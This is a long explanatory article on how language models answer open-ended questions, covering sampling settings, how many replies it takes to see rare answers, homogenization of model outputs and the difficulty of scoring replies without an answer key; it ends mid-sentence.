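# Open-ended questions and the range of answers a language model can give

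## Questions with many good answers, and how a model comes to give one of them

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Some of the requests people give them have one correct answer, such as the plural of the Greek word *polis* or the number of atoms in 6.71 grams of sulfur. Many others, such as "Write a short poem about a sunset", "What is a good Mother's Day gift?" and "Should we fear death?", have several good answers. These are open-ended questions, even when they are phrased as commands. A model could answer one in many different ways, but the person asking usually sees only one reply.

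"Write a metaphor about time" is the stock example in this field. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) sent this prompt 50 times to each of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had another language model label what each of the 750 replies compared time to. A river appeared in 604 replies (80.5%), a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Fire, trains, glaciers and candles were less common. The shares overlap because 132 replies gave several metaphors. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reproduces many river replies from open models, and a typical one reads, "Time is like a river, always flowing, never the same."

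That reply is fine, but a river is one of many good answers to the request, while the question "How many divisors does 196 have?" has only one correct answer, nine.

### Why a question can lack a fixed answer

Some questions have many correct answers. Any familiar tree is a correct answer to "Name a tree", one of the prompts that Parikh (2026) put to 105 language models in *The One-Word Census*. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) gives the example of "Name three cities in Europe", where two replies can both be entirely correct without sharing a city. An atlas can be used to check whether a reply is correct, but not to decide which correct reply to give.

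There is no reference book for checking whether a metaphor is right. People judge poems, riddles, jokes and stories by taste, so replies to requests for them differ in quality by degrees, and two careful readers may rank the replies in opposite orders without either being wrong.

Questions about values are also open, but disagreement over them is less comfortable. Epicurus held that death is nothing to us, since we are not there to experience it. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that death harms us by taking away the goods that more life would have brought. Two people can agree on every fact about dying and still side with different philosophers, and each will think the other wrong, which people seldom think about a rival metaphor. In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) imagine a chatbot that answers "Should we fear death?" with "It's natural to fear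 death, but ultimately it's not useful." Without saying so, the chatbot has chosen to answer the narrower and easier question of whether the fear is useful. Ye and colleagues call this kind of choice, whether of framing, assumption or value, a conceptual decision.

Some questions look open only because the user left something out. For example, someone asks for places to park near 72nd St without naming the city or the time of day. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) classifies this query as critically under-specified, meaning that nobody can answer it well without the missing facts. Once the user supplies them, most of the openness goes away, unlike in the metaphor and death examples. Real queries often mix the two kinds of openness. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), a study of 3,580 queries from five benchmark datasets, classifies "What is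 the best team in the league?" as both incomplete and subjective. Even if the user names the league, people can still disagree about what "best" means.

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) sorts questions by whether the wording makes clear what the user wants and whether the set of valid answers is finite. "Which continent is the most diverse?" is vague because the answer depends on what "diverse" means, but finite because there are only so many continents. "Write a poem about AI" is clear but has infinitely many valid answers. The scheme helps evaluators count answers, since they can check finite ones off a list but have to group infinite ones into kinds. It also assumes that someone outside can judge which answers are valid. On a question like the one about death, much of the disagreement is about which answers are valid.

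A question may also be open in one respect and closed in another. "How many divisors does 196 have?" has one answer but several methods of reaching it. Kirsten and colleagues note that mathematicians know at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many primes. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to eight types of task, each with its own rule for when two replies count as meaningfully different. Replies to "Name one Spanish-speaking country" must name different countries, while solutions to a mathematics problem must use different strategies, riddles must have different creative elements, and advice on a gift must offer different perspectives. For "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?", the answer should not vary.

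### How common such requests are

The best-known count of open-ended queries comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They built a dataset called Infinity-Chat from WildChat, a public collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. They first selected 37,426 single-turn English queries to GPT-4 models, each between 15 and 200 characters long, that WildChat had not flagged as toxic or harmful. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to remove gibberish, greetings and questions about the chatbot itself, reword unclear queries, and classify each remaining query by whether it called for one specific answer or allowed several. This produced 26,070 open-ended queries and 8,817 closed ones, a ratio of about three to one.

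That ratio holds for short, self-contained English requests to one family of models. The filter excludes prompts in other languages, follow-ups within a conversation, and long prompts, such as a contract to summarize or a detailed brief. Long prompts probably carry more context and leave less open, so the share across all chatbot use may well be lower, though these counts cannot confirm it.

Jiang and colleagues also drew up a taxonomy. They labelled about a hundred queries by hand, grouped the labels into 6 categories and 17 subcategories, and had GPT-4o apply these to the rest. The categories of creative content and brainstorming have no subdivisions, so each also counts as one of the 17 subcategories.

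| Category | Subcategories, with their share of the open-ended queries |
|---|---|
| Creative content generation | 58.0% |
| Brainstorming and ideation | 15.2% |
| Open-endedness | Analytical and interpretive questions 22.6%; speculative and hypothetical scenarios 22.2%; abstract conceptual questions 10.0%; philosophical questions 3.5%; ambiguous everyday questions 2.6% |
| Alternative perspectives | Controversial questions 2.5%; value-laden questions 2.3% |
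| Alternative styles | Writing genres 38.5%; communication styles 3.2% |
| Information-seeking | Concept explanations 23.6%; skill development 23.5%; problem solving 19.3%; recommendations 11.0%; personal advice 4.1%; decision support 2.2% |

A query can have several labels, and the shares add up to about 264%, so the average query has between two and three. Creative work is the most common label. Philosophical, controversial and value-laden questions each make up less than 4% of queries, so the metaphor about time is a far more typical request than the question about death.

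Some of the entries are open only in the sense that nobody yet knows the answer. "Is there life on other planets?", for example, has a fixed answer but is listed among the abstract conceptual questions. *WildSEEK* (2026), which sorts information-seeking queries, puts predictions, whose answers lie in the future, in their own category, alongside categories for procedural, analytical and subjective questions.

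Jiang and colleagues checked the model-assigned labels by recruiting 86 people to judge 100 of the open-ended queries, with three people judging each query. For 89% of the queries, a majority agreed that the query was open-ended. They agreed much less on how open the queries were. In about 35% of the judgments, people thought a query had more than 20 reasonable answers, and in about 19% they thought it had fewer than three. The three judges of a single query could answer "fewer than 3", "10 to 20" and "more than 20". Human annotators matched GPT-4o's category labels 74.7% of the time. Readers can therefore use the table to tell large shares from small ones, but not to make much finer comparisons.

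### From probabilities to a reply

A model builds a reply, such as a metaphor, one token at a time rather than choosing it from a list. A token is a word or a piece of a word. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes the procedure as a loop. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model. The loop ends when the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply or the text reaches a length limit.

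Suppose a reply so far reads "Time is a", and suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that only two continuations are possible: "river" with probability 0.8 and "thief" with probability 0.2. Of a hundred runs that get this far, about eighty go on to the river. The model then computes fresh probabilities for whatever follows "river", and these have nothing to do with thieves any more. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities along the way:

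$$P(\text{reply}) = p(t_1 \mid \text{prompt}) \times p(t_2 \mid \text{prompt}, t_1) \times p(t_3 \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, t_2) \times \dots$$

If "that" follows "river" half the time, four in ten of these runs contain "Time is a river that" (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4).

Keeping all the continuations instead of one produces a tree with the prompt at its root and a fork at every draw. Reynolds and McDonell call this tree a multiverse. The full set of replies in the tree, each with its probability, is the model's response distribution for that prompt, and a single reply is one sample from it. At some forks one token has a probability above 99%, while at others many tokens have a real chance of being drawn.

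Twenty successive choices between two plausible options can lead to 2<sup>20</sup> different texts, a little over a million, but most of them might still be about a river. Schaeffer and colleagues collected replies that used the river to make 49 distinct points about time, for instance that no moment can be kept. Whether these differences count as variety in the answer depends on what the user wanted from a metaphor.

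Forks also differ in kind. Reynolds and McDonell distinguish the situations an ambiguous text might describe from the ways a single situation might continue. When a reply to "What is the best team in the league?" opens with the name of a football club, sampling has settled which sport the question is taken to be about. When a reply to the time prompt arrives at "thief", the request was already clear, and the model has chosen one of several possible continuations.

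Temperature is a setting that changes the odds before each draw. The software raises every probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the exponent is 2, so 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.64 and 0.04, which rescale to about 0.94 and 0.06. At 2 the exponent is one half, and the square roots, 0.894 and 0.447, rescale to about 0.67 and 0.33. The odds of "river" over "thief" therefore rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1 at the lower temperature and fall to 2 to 1 at the higher one. Temperature never reverses the order, so "river" stays more probable than "thief" at any setting. As the temperature approaches zero, the most probable token wins every draw, and the tree shrinks to a single path. A real model spreads its probability over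 many thousands of tokens, most of them absurd at any given point. High temperatures make those tokens more probable too, so the text tends to become incoherent.

Top-p cuts off that tail. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose five tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, and top-p is 0.9. The top two add up to only 0.85, so the software also keeps the third. It rescales these three to about 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11, and the other two can no longer be chosen. In the river example, a top-p of 0.75 would remove the thief, which would otherwise appear in one run in five.

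A response distribution therefore depends on both the model and its settings. Jiang and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. Schaeffer and colleagues later used the same settings, except that they set only the temperature for Anthropic's models. Users of some recent models can't adjust either setting. OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that the model ignores both, and it reports the same of Claude Opus 4.7. Parikh requested a temperature of 0 from 105 models, which should reduce the spread of answers. The spread didn't change for 47 of them, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on.

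### What models give, what people give, and what someone could defend

If a thousand people answer the same question, their answers also form a distribution. Neither this distribution nor a model's is the same as the set of defensible answers. An answer is defensible if a reasonable person could give and support it, even if no model or respondent ever has. Sampling and surveys show how often answers are given, but they cannot show that an answer is defensible, because that requires someone to examine the answer and the reasons for it. For example, Nagel's argument would be no weaker if every model and every respondent agreed with Epicurus.

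The metaphor about time shows how the three can differ. Jorge Luis Borges called time a river, a tiger and a fire in an essay quoted in *The Epistemic Limits of Impactful Dreams*. The models also compare time to a river. The tiger is a good human answer, but it is not among the 14 comparisons that Schaeffer and colleagues found in at least seven of their 750 replies, so the models produced it very rarely or never. Fire appeared in 45 replies, always as a later item in a list of metaphors. *The critical role of interference control in metaphor comprehension* uses the familiar "Time is money" to explain what a metaphor is, but of the 31 replies that compared time to currency, only one offered that comparison alone.

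A model can also give an answer that is hard to defend. *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (2026) lists "Time is vast", which is barely a metaphor, among Gemini's ordinary replies to the prompt. For Claude, the paper lists the river as the ordinary reply, but it also reports "Time is a dumbwaiter in the mansion of existence", which came from a special method for drawing out unusual replies. The dumbwaiter is eccentric but defensible, and Claude could evidently produce it once the set-up changed.

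Jiang and colleagues collected no human metaphors, so we don't know how often people would answer with a river. For one-word questions, Parikh compared the models' answers with older surveys in which American undergraduates listed members of a category, counting the item each student gave first. Oak was the first tree listed by 31% of students and made up 95% of the models' answers. Orange was the first fruit for 14% of students but appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers. Tomato was the first vegetable for 11% of students and 0.2% of the models' answers, a difference that is easier to defend because botanists class the tomato as a fruit.

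The human figures should not be treated as the standard. Asked for a country, 66% of the students named their own, the United States, which the models named twice in 820 answers. The students' figure reflects who filled in the survey, not which countries are valid answers. Samples of people also miss valid answers. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) illustrates its method with a handful of uses for a rope. One person suggested wearing it as a belt, and one model suggested using it as a lash. Both uses are workable, but neither has a counterpart in the other group's replies.

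## What one reply fails to show

Someone who asks for a metaphor about time and gets a river learns that the model can compare time to a river. The reply doesn't show how common rivers are among the model's replies, how much the other replies vary, or whether one in a thousand would be offensive. If the person rewords the request and gets a thief, the difference may be due to the new wording or to chance. A single reply also doesn't show the conceptual decisions behind it.

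### How many replies it takes to see an answer

One reply that uses a river is weak evidence of how often a model uses one. At the usual 95% confidence level, it is consistent with any share of replies from 5% to 100%. Ten rivers in a row are stronger evidence, but a run that long would still happen about 5% of the time if 26% of the model's replies used something else.

For an answer that makes up a share *p* of the response distribution, the chance that *n* samples all miss it is

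$$P(\text{all miss}) = (1-p)^n$$

If a model gives an answer 5% of the time, the probability that ten samples don't include it is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 59 samples, because 0.95<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 when *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4.

| Share of the model's replies | Chance that 10 samples all miss it | Chance that 50 samples all miss it | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it |
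|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | under 0.01% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | 99.99% | 99.95% | about 300,000 |

The formula assumes independent samples, which a user gets by sending the same prompt in a fresh conversation each time. Typing "give me another" in the same conversation doesn't produce an independent sample, because the model then continues a text that already contains its first reply.

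One reply doesn't show how common an answer is, and estimating its share takes more samples. The standard error of an observed share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true share and *n* is the number of samples. For an answer that the model gives half the time, that is 16 percentage points with ten samples and 5 points with a hundred. Someone who reads ten replies could easily see this answer three or seven times.

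### Answers that never turn up

If *n* sampled replies include no offensive ones, the true rate of offensive replies may still be above zero. The largest rate *p* that would leave a 5% chance of this result solves (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing the harms of medical treatments, recommends it for samples larger than 30 and warns against reading "zero events" as proof of safety. Fifty replies with none offensive put the rate below about 6%, and 300 put it below 1%. Similarly, if a model gives fifty metaphors and none is a tiger, tigers could still make up one in twenty of its replies.

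Researchers do make this mistake. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model's tools failed at random at preset rates. The three lowest rates were 1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 10,000, each tested in thirty runs of at most 50 trials. A first analysis found no failures in any of the 90 runs. That looked like a finding about the model, but at each of these rates, 28 or more of the thirty runs would be expected to have no failures anyway. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which tests models on huge numbers of simple mathematics problems, handles zeros better. Where a model made no errors at an evaluation size of one million, the paper gives a range from 0 to 0.00053%. The upper limit is 5.3/*n*, which corresponds to 99.5% confidence, rather than the 3/*n* used for 95%.

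The Good–Turing estimate, due to the statistician I. J. Good, can also account for answers that nobody thought to look for. The share of samples that occur exactly once estimates the chance that the next sample will be something new. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses this estimate in an argument about facts that appear only once in training data. If seven of ten replies use a river as the comparison and the other three use a sculptor, a weaver and a thief, three comparisons occur once, so the next reply has roughly a 30% chance of bringing a new one. With only ten samples, this is very rough. The estimate also depends on what someone decides to count as the same answer. If two replies match only when every word matches, almost every reply occurs once and the estimate is close to 100%.

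Very rare replies are hard to find by plain sampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, say that reliably estimating the probability of a 1-in-100,000 event takes around a million samples. They also explain that such events matter because ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a reply with a one-in-a-million chance per message would occur about 2,500 times daily.

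Their alternative has the model write many replies in parallel and pause at set points. The software groups the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to end in the target event. It then copies replies in the sparse groups, drops some from the crowded ones, and adjusts the weight of each so that the final estimate stays correct on average. In one test, a very small model continued a children's story about a girl and a cabinet. About 13 of 1,048,576 ordinary samples were toxic according to an automatic classifier. With the method's budget of 14,336 samples, ordinary sampling would usually have found none. The best settings gave averages close to the true rate and were about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, while a poor setting was less efficient. Even with the best settings, results varied between runs by more than the size of the estimate, so a single run could mislead badly.

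In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate, for each of many queries, the probability that a sampled reply shows some unwanted behaviour, such as giving useful instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They take the ten highest probabilities, fit a line to how those values rise as the set of queries grows, and extend it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. When they went from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, which is close enough to tell a one-in-a-hundred probability from a one-in-a-million one. But each forecast rests on only ten queries, so it depends on which queries happened to be in the small set.

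*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, but its models always choose the most probable token, so only the input is random. The estimates measure how often an unusual prompt triggers an output, not how often one prompt leads to an unusual reply.

All three methods need a target that someone can define and score in advance. That suits toxicity, but it works much less well for a question like the one about death, where a reader might most want a good argument that nobody anticipated.

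### Did the new wording matter?

People who write prompts usually compare them by trying each one once and reading the reply. In the earlier example, the river comes up 80% of the time and the thief 20%. If a user rewords the request in a way that has no effect on these odds, the two replies will still differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

Suppose instead that the new wording really cuts the river's share from 80% to 50%. An 80% chance of detecting that drop at the 5% significance level requires about 40 replies to each prompt, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. Detecting a drop to only 70% with the same probability requires about 290 replies to each.

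Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, watched people without AI expertise design prompts and found that they routinely over-generalized from single outputs. Some stopped as soon as the behaviour they wanted appeared once. Others gave up on a promising prompt after one failure. Both habits can mislead people when a prompt works only some of the time. Suppose one prompt works 30% of the time and another works 90% of the time. If someone tries each once, both will pass or both will fail 34% of the time, and they won't learn which is better.

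Collecting many replies to each prompt can reveal behavior that a single try would probably miss. In *Visual Fingerprints for LLM Generation Comparison*, Alnouri, Hintereiter and colleagues (2026) asked a small Llama model what the right action is according to G. E. Moore's "ideal utilitarianism". They collected 100 replies to each of three wordings: polite, neutral and rude. The rude wording consistently drew refusals, in line with earlier research, and the polite one consistently got an answer. Unexpectedly, the neutral wording also drew some refusals, which someone who tried it once and got an answer would have had no reason to suspect. The test used one question and one very small model, so it is better evidence for the value of repeated sampling than for the effect of politeness.

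### Why researchers still read five to ten replies

People who work with language models for a living know most of this, but many still judge a prompt by reading a few replies. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers (ten PhD students, two industry scientists and a faculty member) about how they deal with randomness. They held the interviews before they designed GROVE, a display that merges many replies into one graph.

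The researchers cared about randomness for different, sometimes conflicting reasons. Two worked on creative writing and wanted to offer writers a range of story directions. Five generated data, such as movie reviews, by sending a model the same prompt many times, and overly uniform data was a serious problem for them. One wanted the spread of replies to match the spread of answers from real people. Another had built a panel of simulated scientific experts and saw no point in having several if they all gave the same advice. People building systems for end users saw variation as a liability, but they wanted only the meaning to stay the same, while the phrasing could vary.

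The researchers all talked about "the distribution" of replies but had no common definition of it. A set of numbers has an average and a spread, but with texts someone first has to decide which differences count. One researcher had asked for stories about a boy and his pet and received many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and wondered whether such stories were similar. The researchers still looked for rough counterparts of the statistical ideas, including a typical reply, the amount of spread, the places where replies diverge, and outliers. One researcher called the whole procedure an "impression test".

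About 61% said they often start with automatic metrics, but several found that the available ones didn't fit their task. One asked, for example, how you would measure an empathetic reaction. So they read replies themselves, often sampling only five to ten to see the range, because replies cost money to generate and many similar texts are tiring to read and hard to compare. But one had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts hundreds of times by hand in ChatGPT, looking for unusual behaviour.

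These researchers considered outliers especially important for safety and reliability, but they read so few replies that they would often miss them. Someone who reads five samples has a 77% chance of missing a reply that occurs 5% of the time, and someone who reads ten has a 90% chance of missing one that occurs 1% of the time. Reading ten replies is a reasonable way to learn a model's typical behaviour, but a poor way to learn its occasional behaviour. The thirteen participants were recruited through personal contacts, so the study can't show how common it is to read so few replies. The sessions also included a demonstration of an early version of the display, which may have influenced what participants said they needed.

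### What several replies do to trust

If one reply gives a false impression of certainty, showing several might correct it. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, tested this with 19 people at one university, nearly all graduate students. Each person considered one of four questions and saw GPT-4's answer in three forms: a single reply, ten replies, and ten replies with colours marking the parts they shared. After each one, they filled in standard questionnaires on workload, trust, and how humanlike the system seemed.

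The form of the display had no statistically significant effect on answers to any of the questionnaires, though a study of 19 people could easily have missed a real effect. Reif and colleagues cite this study as showing that a single reply fosters undue trust, a stronger claim than the result supports.

The interviews are more informative, and participants reacted differently to seeing several replies. One participant, given a logic puzzle, was inclined to trust a single reply but concluded from ten conflicting ones that the model had "no idea what it's talking about". Another saw the same answer ten times to a question about Jupiter's density and trusted the model more as a result. On a question about work-life balance, one person liked having several pieces of advice to choose from, while another noticed that some of them conflicted. One participant, however, took varied replies as a sign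 of wide knowledge.

Agreement among replies can also mislead, because repeated sampling shows what a model tends to say, which may be false. In the logic puzzle, Keira and Clarissa have brothers, Keira is the oldest in her family and Clarissa is the youngest in hers, and the model must work out who has an elder brother. The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten replies that the paper reproduces begin by naming Keira.

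### Good for each user, similar for everyone

Seeing only one reply can create a problem for a group even when it harms no one in particular. Suppose thirty pupils each ask a chatbot for a metaphor about time, and the model answers with a river 80% of the time. About 24 of them will hand in the river metaphor. Each pupil has a good metaphor and no way of telling that it is the common one, but their teacher, who reads all thirty, will notice at once.

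Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested whether something similar happens when people do the writing themselves. In an online experiment, people wrote short stories, some with access to story ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with this access as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, with the largest gains for the less creative writers. Those stories were also more similar to one another than the stories people wrote alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma: each writer does better by using the model, but the group produces a narrower range of stories. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski studied the same problem that year in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*.

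These experiments used models that are now old, and later reviews repeat the finding more than they retest it. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation* calls AI both a creative equalizer and a creative homogenizer, and *Creativity beyond the isolated mind* also describes individual gains alongside a collective loss. Both evidently take the loss of variety from the same story-writing experiment, so they shouldn't count as two further confirmations. The second review qualifies the finding with a meta-analysis of human–AI collaboration, in which outcomes varied a great deal with the strengths of the people and the AI and with how they divided the work.

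Newer work examines whether the loss is avoidable. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested prompts meant to steer models away from stock ideas. Some made individual ideas rarer and more novel, but across models the ideas remained similar and leaned heavily towards digital technology. The experiment compared models' ideas with each other, so it doesn't show what people would have done with them. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) suggests that giving people AI partners with different personas can reduce the similarity. If that holds up, some of the similarity comes from everyone consulting the same assistant in the same way and isn't an inevitable result of using AI.

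### When one reply is enough

Most people who ask for a wedding toast need only one. They can read it, judge it and change what they don't like, and it doesn't matter to them whether the model would have written it 80% of the time or 2%. The same is true of any request where the user can tell a good reply from a bad one and nobody minds if other people get something similar. One reply is also enough when the model gives almost the same answer every time. Reif and colleagues asked a model to name a Greek god or goddess at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, and it kept answering Zeus.

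Generating ten replies costs about ten times as much as generating one. The difference is trivial for someone who wants a toast but a real expense for an evaluator. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) drew at least 16,384 samples per problem from each model, about 500 million for a single mathematics benchmark.

An ordinary user will run out of attention before money. At 240 words a minute, a 300-word reply takes 75 seconds to read, and the 59 replies needed to catch an answer that appears 5% of the time take about an hour and a quarter. Swoopes and colleagues allowed people up to two minutes to read one reply and up to four to read ten, so those who saw ten had at most 24 seconds for each on average. The researchers suspect that some participants didn't engage closely with all ten, which might explain why reported workload didn't rise.

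Collecting many replies is most useful when someone plans to make a claim about the model, build a product on it, or rely on it for a decision that a different answer would have changed. Someone making such a decision can also ask for several answers in one reply. This takes little effort and can bring up ideas that single answers rarely contain, such as the comparison of time to fire. But a list doesn't show how often the model would have given each item on its own, so it is more useful for finding ideas than for learning what the model usually says.

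## Judging replies when there is no answer key

Open-ended questions such as "Should we fear death?" have no answer key, unlike the problems in a mathematics benchmark. To judge which of fifty replies are good, evaluators have to find a substitute, and the meaning of a high score depends on which one they choose.

### Narrowing the question

The easiest approach is to turn the question into multiple choice. The evaluator writes the options, the model picks one, and software counts the picks. "Should we fear death?" might get the options "yes", "no" and "it depends". The counts are easy to compare between models, or between a model and a survey of people. But Epicurus would pick "no" because he thought death is nothing to us, and so would someone who thinks death is terrible but that worrying won't help. The software counts these as the same answer, and the model can't give an answer the evaluator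 didn't think of.

In *Too Open for Opinion?*, a position paper about researchers who use language models to simulate public opinion, mostly with closed questions, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue for free answers. They say free text shows topics, viewpoints and reasoning, brings up views nobody anticipated, and reduces the bias that researchers introduce when they write the options. Someone still has to sort free answers into groups before counting them, so the researcher's categories come back at that stage. But a researcher who sorts afterwards can add a category for a surprising answer, and a critic can sort the same texts differently, which isn't possible with ticked boxes.

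Another way to narrow the question is to write a good answer in advance and score each reply by how well it matches. This works when every good reply must contain certain facts. But if the reference answer for a metaphor about time were a river, the fiftieth reply to use a river would score well and a reply that used a tiger would score badly. *OmniBench* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also criticizes AlignBench, an earlier benchmark of open-ended questions, because its hand-prepared reference answers may be incomplete, especially for long replies.

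Wang and colleagues' benchmark has 1,267 questions in Chinese, most of them from real users. For the open-ended ones, several models answer each question, Claude 3.7 merges the answers into one, and the key points of the merged answer become a checklist that people review. A good point that none of the models raised would usually earn nothing for completeness. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by using checklists only for facts and completeness. They check other factual claims by web search and have models grade qualities such as insight on general five-point scales. The combined scores rank replies much as people do (Kendall's tau-b, a measure of rank agreement, is 0.851). But the open-ended questions exclude creative writing, so this result is little evidence of how well the method would judge poems or metaphors.

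### Asking people which reply is better

Pairwise preference doesn't require anyone to define a good answer. People read two replies to the same request and say which is better, and the evaluator counts the votes. The votes don't show why people chose a reply, or whether the winner was good or only less bad. Evaluators usually average the votes, which hides disagreement.

Suppose 25 people compare replies A and B on a five-point scale, from +2 for "A is much better" to −2 for "B is much better", with 0 for "similar". The table shows four ways the panel could vote. Entropy measures how widely the votes spread over the options. It is −∑ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*, where *p* is each option's share of the votes. With five options, it ranges from 0 to 2.32 bits.

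| How the 25 people vote | Mean | Standard deviation | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 much prefer A, 12 much prefer B | 0.08 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| All 25 find them similar | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 people choose each option | 0 | 1.4 | 2.32 |
| 13 much prefer A, 12 slightly prefer A | 1.52 | 0.5 | 1.00 |

The top two panels have almost the same mean, although one is sharply divided and the other is indifferent. Their entropies differ, but entropy ignores the order of the options, so the divided panel has the same entropy as one in which everybody prefers A. Someone who wants to know whether people disagree needs the votes, or at least more than one summary of them.

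Small panels make disagreement harder to detect. Preference datasets typically have about three raters per item. If three raters are drawn at random from a population split 52 to 48, they will all choose the same side about a quarter of the time (0.52<sup>3</sup> + 0.48<sup>3</sup>), and the item will look uncontroversial.

Jiang and colleagues therefore collected 25 judgments per item for part of Infinity-Chat. For each of 50 prompts, people rated 15 replies from 1 to 5 (18,750 ratings in total) and compared 10 pairs of replies (12,500 comparisons). The 31,250 annotations came from 2,296 people recruited online, all with English as their first language and nearly three-quarters of them American or British. Entropy tended to be high for the pairs, and for some pairs the votes were spread almost evenly over all five options.

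### How closely automatic scores follow people

Hiring 25 people to rate every reply is too expensive for most purposes, so developers use models instead. Jiang and colleagues tested three kinds of model-based scores on the same replies. An LLM judge receives the request, the reply and grading instructions, and returns a score from 1 to 5. The judges in this study were GPT-4o and Prometheus, an open model built for grading. A reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of replies, returns a single number. The simplest score is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. Jiang and colleagues treated lower perplexity as higher quality, which at least rewards fluent writing.

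They then measured how well each score correlated with the average human rating, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. They repeated this for replies that people rated similarly and for replies that people disagreed about. They call the correlations Pearson's in the text and Spearman's in the tables, so small differences aren't worth interpreting.

| Type of score (average over models) | All 750 replies | Closest-rated 40%, chosen within each prompt | Closest-rated 40%, chosen across all prompts | 120 replies with highest entropy |
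|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, 56 language models | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Six reward models | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Four LLM judge set-ups | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

None of these is a close match, even on the full set. Individual models varied widely. GPT-4o, asked for an overall score, reached 0.43, and the reward models ranged from 0.08 to 0.46. On the 500 pairs, the difference between GPT-4o's two scores correlated with people's preferences at only 0.24, compared with 0.43 for perplexity from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. A judge that can only give whole numbers from 1 to 5 probably gives both replies the same score in many pairs, which may explain some of the gap.

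Jiang and colleagues conclude that all three kinds of score match people less well when replies are similar in quality or when people disagree. The case for similar quality is weaker than it looks. A correlation shows how well scores track differences, and these replies were selected for having small ones. If a judge has a correlation *r* on the full set, and the spread of human ratings shrinks to a fraction *u* of its former size while the judge's errors stay the same, the new correlation is

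$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

Halving the spread of the ratings lowers GPT-4o's correlation from 0.43 to 0.23, even if it judges just as well. The table fits this explanation. The correlations fall sharply when replies are selected across all prompts, because the remaining replies all have similar ratings. Selecting within each prompt preserves the differences in ratings between prompts, and the correlations for perplexity and reward models barely change. At a milder cut-off of 60%, perplexity's correlation rises to 0.41.

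Perplexity clearly correlates less well with human ratings when people disagree, but reward models and LLM judges do only slightly worse on the 120 most divided replies. On the 30 most divided, the average correlations for all three are within about 0.11 of zero, but a correlation from 30 items has a standard error of nearly 0.2. The result also depends on the measure of disagreement. When replies are ranked by the share of people outside the largest group, reward models have slightly higher correlations on the most divided replies than on the full set. Part of any fall could also come from noise in the human averages, since the mean of 25 ratings split between 1 and 5 has a standard error of 0.4 points.

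For pairs, the drop looks dramatic. On the 65% of pairs with the most disagreement, GPT-4o's correlation falls from 0.24 to 0.03. But the formula that picks out these pairs is

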